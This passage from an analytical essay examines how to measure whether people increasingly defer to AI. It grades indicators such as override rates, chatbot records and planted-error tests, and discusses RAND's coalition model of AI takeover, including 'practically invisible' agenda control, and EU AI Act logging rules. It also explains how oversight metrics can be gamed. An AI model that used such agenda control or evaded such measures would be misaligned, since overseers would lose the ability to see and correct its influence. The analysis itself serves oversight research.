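Two unrelated series can easily pass that threshold if both are rising. Suppose the share of adults who use chatbots in eight successive quarters is 33, 36, 38, 40, 43, 45, 47 and 49%, and a girl's height in the same quarters is 110, 111, 113, 114, 116, 117, 119 and 120 centimeters. The correlation is 0.996. The usual remedy is differencing, which means comparing the quarterly changes instead of the levels. This lowers the correlation to 0.09.

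Differencing eight quarterly readings leaves only seven changes, though, which raises the correlation needed for statistical significance to about 0.75. Testing for a lead of two quarters leaves five pairs and raises it to 0.88. If the true correlation between the changes were 0.5, researchers would need about 29 pairs, or seven and a half years of quarterly data, for an 80% chance of detecting it. Monthly data would provide that many pairs in two and a half years, but neighboring months tend to be similar, so each month adds less information than a quarter would.

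OpenAI's monthly figures cover July 2024 to September 2026, which is nearly long enough for the comparison. The comparison also needs a profession's retention rate, and no profession is known to publish one.

Researchers could learn sooner by following individuals. A national series may not change direction even once in ten years, but if 800 people stop checking AI answers at different times, each is a separate case. In a two-year study, researchers could test whether those people then began to give up their own judgments more often than people who kept checking. If they did, that would be a good reason to expect the same order in national figures, but wouldn't guarantee it.

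### Anthropic's claim to have a leading indicator

In January 2026 Anthropic introduced five new measurements of how people use Claude, including the complexity of tasks and how much Claude decides by itself. It called them "a leading indicator of AI's potential economic impacts". The announcement reports no test of whether they changed before employment, wages or productivity did. Anthropic could not have run one, because it had only one reading of the new measurements, from November 2025. It had four readings of an older measure, the share of conversations that count as automation. With only four readings, that measure's correlation with an economic measure would have to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

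It is still reasonable to expect Claude's usage records to give early warning. Anthropic (2026) expects AI to have its earliest effects in the areas where it does the most work. If accountants hand over most of their bookkeeping to Claude this spring, their firms might hire fewer trainees next year, and Claude's records would show the shift in bookkeeping before hiring fell.

But the order could be the reverse. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) warns that adoption probably moves with changes in wages and employment. For example, an accounting firm that has just laid off a third of its staff may tell the rest to use AI, so Claude use would rise after employment fell. Records from one company may also be unrepresentative. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) notes that they reflect one platform's users. It also cites a review in which different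 measures of jobs' exposure to AI often led to contradictory conclusions.

Anthropic also raised something close to a false alarm in November 2025, when it was still reporting that users increasingly entrusted Claude with autonomy. That month's data later showed that the share of directive conversations had fallen. The index's newer daily samples will eventually provide many more readings, but later readings may not be comparable with earlier ones because Anthropic expects that classifying Claude's work accurately will remain "a moving target".

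In *Can Online GenAI Discussion Serve as Bellwether for Labor Market Shifts?*, Hong Shen (2025) tested whether the amount of discussion of language models in the news and on Reddit predicts later changes in job postings, hiring, job tenure and unemployment. Using four methods and 13 groups of occupations, Shen found that discussion predicted employment changes one to seven months ahead. Testing every combination of 13 groups, five outcomes and seven monthly lags would involve 455 comparisons, of which about 23 would pass a 5% test by chance. The finding would therefore be more convincing if it held in data from later years.

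Even if an indicator were proven to predict changes in employment, that would not show that it predicts deference to AI. Accountants could lose work to AI while those who remain contradict it as often as before.

### Grades for each kind of indicator

The table gives each indicator two grades for how well it could show that people increasingly defer to AI. The first is for the data that exist now, and the second is for the best data that someone could realistically collect. An A means a sustained change would be strong evidence by itself. A B means it would be good evidence if another measure shows the same trend, a C means it would be a hint, and a D means it would be hardly any evidence.

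All the timings are arguments about how people probably behave. Nobody has tested any of them against falling retention.

| Indicator | What it counts | Closeness to deference | Likely timing (argued, none tested) | Existing record | Main distortion | Who holds the data | Grade now / at best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice experiments | Right answers kept after wrong advice | High | Coincident: they record how people respond that day | Separate studies, no yearly series | Low stakes, a different AI each time | Researchers | D / B |
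| Surveys of general trust | Attitudes to AI and its makers | Low | Unclear: concern and use have both risen | Since 2021 | What people take "AI" to mean | Pollsters | D / D |
| Surveys of behavior | Acting on advice without checking it | Fairly high | Coincident: people report recent actions | Mostly single readings | Memory, embarrassment, wording | Pollsters | D / C |
| Clinical decisions | Now overrides; at best retention, with first answers recorded | Low for overrides, high for retention | Coincident: retention is the target itself | Four years for one AI tool, longer for drug warnings | AI accuracy, alert design, mix of patients | Hospitals, software suppliers | D / A |
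| Risk scores in courts, police and prisons | Departures from the score or recommendation | Moderate | Coincident: officials decide with the score in view | Decades of scores, few yearly counts of departures | Cut-offs, paperwork, fear of blame | Public agencies | C / B |
| Search behavior | Now clicks; at best sources opened on serious questions | Low for clicks, moderate for source checks | Leading: people may stop checking before they stop disagreeing | Since 2016, with changes of data supplier | Page layout, more pages with AI summaries | Search companies, research panels | D / B |
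| Chatbot records | Now broad types of request; at best requests for verdicts and instructions | Moderate | Leading: people ask before they act | Monthly since July 2024 | New models, users and classifiers | AI companies | D / B |
| Delegation at work | Now whole tasks handed over; at best AI work that nobody reviews | Moderate | Leading: nobody can disagree with work they haven't read | Five one-week samples to February 2026, then a new method | Moves between products, better AI | AI companies, employers | D / B |
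| Uncaught errors | Now court cases; at best planted errors that reviewers catch | Fairly high | Lagging for court cases, which surface later; coincident for planted errors | Court cases since 2023 | Number of filings, courts' vigilance, plants that are too easy | A public database, employers | D / A |
| Unaided skill | Performance without AI | Low: a result of deference | Lagging: skills fade after practice stops | A few before-and-after studies | Mix of cases, ordinary learning | Hospitals, employers | D / C |

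Neither of the measures that could earn an A gives early warning. Retention with a recorded first answer is the target itself, and a planted-error test measures something very close to it. Measures that might change sooner get a B at best because they can change for more reasons. For example, a pharmacist may stop opening the sources behind AI summaries because she has found the summaries are right about common drugs, yet still reject a summary when she knows better. Her source-checking rate would fall, but her retention rate would not. An organization that wants early warning would therefore have to accept some false alarms, and could use a planted-error test to check each alarm.

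Risk scores get a C, even though the published departure rates are old and hard to compare, because many of the formulas stayed the same for years. That rules out the most common innocent explanation for falling overrides, which is that the tool improved. Few hospital or chatbot records have this advantage. The grade applies only to simple scores, not to chatbots that officials consult.

General trust in AI has one of the steadier records, but its reliability grade is D at best. More interviews would make the figures more precise but wouldn't make trust a better indicator of deference, because people follow advice they don't trust, and stated trust only weakly predicts whether they say they would defer.

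Reliability also varies greatly. Similar experiments have given noticeably different results, and published estimates of how many searches end without a click disagree widely. Large polls and large samples of chatbot conversations contain little random error, but a large sample doesn't correct for changes to the product between readings, so chatbot records get a D for now.

### Attempts to track society as a whole

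Some researchers want to measure AI's influence on society directly instead of building up from doctors and web searches. Kulveit and colleagues, who described gradual disempowerment, called for a set of metrics that includes:

- AI's share of the economy, counted separately from labor and capital;
- the share of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI, and the amount AI systems spend without supervision;
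- the share of widely consumed content that people created;
- the complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can still understand it.

Most of these indicators would measure how much work AI does, not how much people defer to it, since people may still check that work. Laws can also grow more complex for reasons unrelated to AI. Counting corporate decisions made primarily by AI would require defining "primarily", because a board that approves an AI's plan unchanged has still formally made the decision. Unsupervised spending by AI looks like the most practical indicator because companies already record who approves payments, and larger purchases automatically count for more.

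The research organization RAND has a more formal proposal, based on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions. In this theory, a coalition is decisive if its members can settle the outcome whenever they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would end that power. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) proposes tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

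A committee of five that decides by majority has ten possible groups of three, each just large enough to carry a vote. If an AI takes one of the five seats, the number of all-human groups falls from ten to four, the largest drop caused by any single AI member. A second AI reduces the number to one. A third reduces it to zero, and the three AIs can then decide without any person's agreement.

This approach would detect a change that override rates miss. In the refund example, when the AI replaces the clerk, the minimal coalition changes from one person to one AI, but the manager's override count stays at zero. An organization could list its main types of decision once a year and record whose agreement each one needs.

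Its weakness is that it counts formal power. If all five committee members are human and each copies the same chatbot's answer, every coalition is still entirely human. Moon and Boudreaux do include a subtler route, which they call agenda control, where an AI shapes the options that reach people. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux describes it as "practically invisible", since nobody sees the options the AI left out. An employer could make some of it visible. If an AI picks 10 of 300 job applicants for a human panel, the panel could also read 20 randomly chosen rejected applications and count how many of those applicants it would have wanted to interview.

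The model has an end state in which a single minimal coalition decides everything. A country ruled by one human dictator would fit that description too, so a monitor would need to record who is in the coalition as well as how many coalitions remain.

Boudreaux also names three trends to watch: how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision an AI handles. Override rates have the problems already described, but decision time deserves more attention than it gets. If a caseworker's caseload doubles, her time per case halves immediately, but it may be months before she starts accepting the AI's answers. Time per case could therefore be a leading indicator, although it also falls when staff gain experience or the software gets faster. RAND is developing "agency audits", which would assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making.

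*The AI Power Disparity Index*, by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, proposes an index, not yet built, that would track the power technology companies, governments, academia and civil society have over one another. For each pair, it would describe one side's resources, how it can use them, which of the other side's actions it can affect, how much it changes the probability of those actions, and what each side gives up in the process. The index deliberately leaves out the power of algorithms. A technology company could gain power on it by hiring a university's best researchers, without anyone deferring to an AI.

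However, one part of the index, the change in the probability of an action, would suit a study of deference. Researchers can estimate this change in a randomized experiment by showing advice to some people and hiding it from others.

The public dashboard *Tracking AI Influence* aims to gather important metrics of AI's influence on the economy, culture and social systems, along with recent news. Influence is again broader than deference. If AI-written songs become popular, AI has more influence on culture, but listeners haven't let it make a judgment for them. The news items can also mislead as evidence of a trend, because their number rises when journalists take more interest in the subject.

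### How a combined index can hide opposite movements

A combined index turns several measures into one number, usually with a weighted average:

**index = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ**

Each *x* is a measure on a common scale and each *w* is its weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Suppose an index of deference has two parts, both set to 100 in the first year. Five years later, the search measure has risen to 120 because people check fewer sources, and the clinical measure has fallen to 80 because doctors stand by their own diagnoses more often. With equal weights, the index is still 100, as if nothing had changed. It rises to 108 if the search measure gets 70% of the weight, and falls to 92 if the clinical measure does.

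No statistical rule can determine the right weights, because the choice depends on whether careless searching matters more than careless diagnosis. Kim and colleagues propose asking experts in rounds. The experts answer separately, read a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own until the answers stop changing. This could produce agreement on the weights, but they acknowledge that different dimensions of power may not be comparable at all. Deference in different settings may not be comparable either.

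They plan to follow a handbook from the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which recommends testing how sensitive an index is to the choices made in building it. In the example, they would publish the whole range from 92 to 108, so readers could see that the index can't show whether deference has risen.

It would be better to publish the measures side by side and count how many moved toward more deference. If ten independent measures each had an even chance of moving either way, nine or more would move toward deference only about 1% of the time. But a popular new chatbot could move several real measures in the same month, so nine out of ten would be weaker evidence than the 1% figure suggests.

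### When a measure becomes a target

A good indicator can stop working once someone's job depends on it (Goodhart's law), and override rates are especially vulnerable to this.

Suppose a benefits office wants to prove that people are in charge, so it requires staff to override at least 10% of an AI's yes/no recommendations. Out of 100 recommendations, five are wrong. A careful caseworker spots four of the errors and overrides them, so 99 decisions are right. She still needs six more overrides to meet the requirement. If she picks them at random from the other 96 cases, nearly all of them will make a right decision wrong, leaving about 93 right decisions, compared with 95 if the office had followed the AI every time.

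The override rate would rise from 4% to 10% while the decisions got worse. An analyst who didn't know about the quota might conclude that staff had become more independent.

Other targets can also be gamed. If managers reward staff for recording a first answer, some will type anything, or look at the AI's answer on another screen first. If a rule requires someone to open every AI-written document, staff can comply without reading them. Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes decisions, but an organization could meet such a minimum by adding people who sign whatever they receive. An AI company under pressure to make its chatbot give fewer verdicts could train it to write "you might consider leaving" instead of "leave", and users might follow the advice just as often.

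Planted errors stay more reliable than the other measures when reviewers are judged on them, because the easiest way to catch the errors is to check the work. Reviewers could still learn to recognize planted errors, so an employer would need to vary them. The best protection for the other measures is to keep them out of decisions about pay and rankings. A hospital that collects first answers could publish only department totals and leave the analysis to someone who doesn't manage the staff.

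### What European law will require organizations to record

Companies and agencies hold most of the data needed for the better versions of these measures, and few have a reason to publish them. The EU's AI Act will require some of them to keep relevant records, but later than lawmakers first planned. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems:

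| Systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit and policing | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030, at the latest |

The duties don't apply to other systems in use before the relevant date unless their design changes significantly. A company that installs a hiring tool in November 2027 and never redesigns it could therefore stay exempt. The 2030 date may matter for VioGén and RisCanvi if the Act covers them. It may not cover RisCanvi, because Dribia doesn't consider its formulas to be AI.

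*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and monitor how the system operates. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the logs must also show who verified the result. The article has no general requirement to record a person's own judgment or whether they overrode the AI.

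Organizations that use these systems must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that an organizational chart is not enough to prove oversight. It recommends recording who the reviewer is, what they have authority to decide, when they should intervene and whom they should alert.

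*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* similarly criticizes current logs, which typically record inputs, outputs, times and errors, and so miss failures in how people and AI divide the work. It proposes also recording when authority passes between a person and an AI, when someone does an oversight check, and who is responsible for the final decision. An analyst could then count reviewed decisions and changes in who decides. The log would still lack the person's first answer, which is needed to calculate a retention rate.

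Outsiders will have little access. Under the amended Article 77, public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can request documentation through the national regulator, which can obtain it from the company. The article gives no such right to researchers or journalists. Police who use AI to identify people in recorded footage must file annual reports under the Act, but these go to regulators and cover how the police use the system, not how often officers reject a match.

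The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also too short to measure a trend. It provides two quarterly readings, and a reasonable test of whether an indicator gives early warning needs about 30. An organization could delete the individual logs on schedule but keep monthly totals of disagreements, retained judgments and cases reviewed, along with the version of the AI in use. If European employers and agencies started doing this in December 2027, they would have 30 quarterly readings by the middle of 2035.
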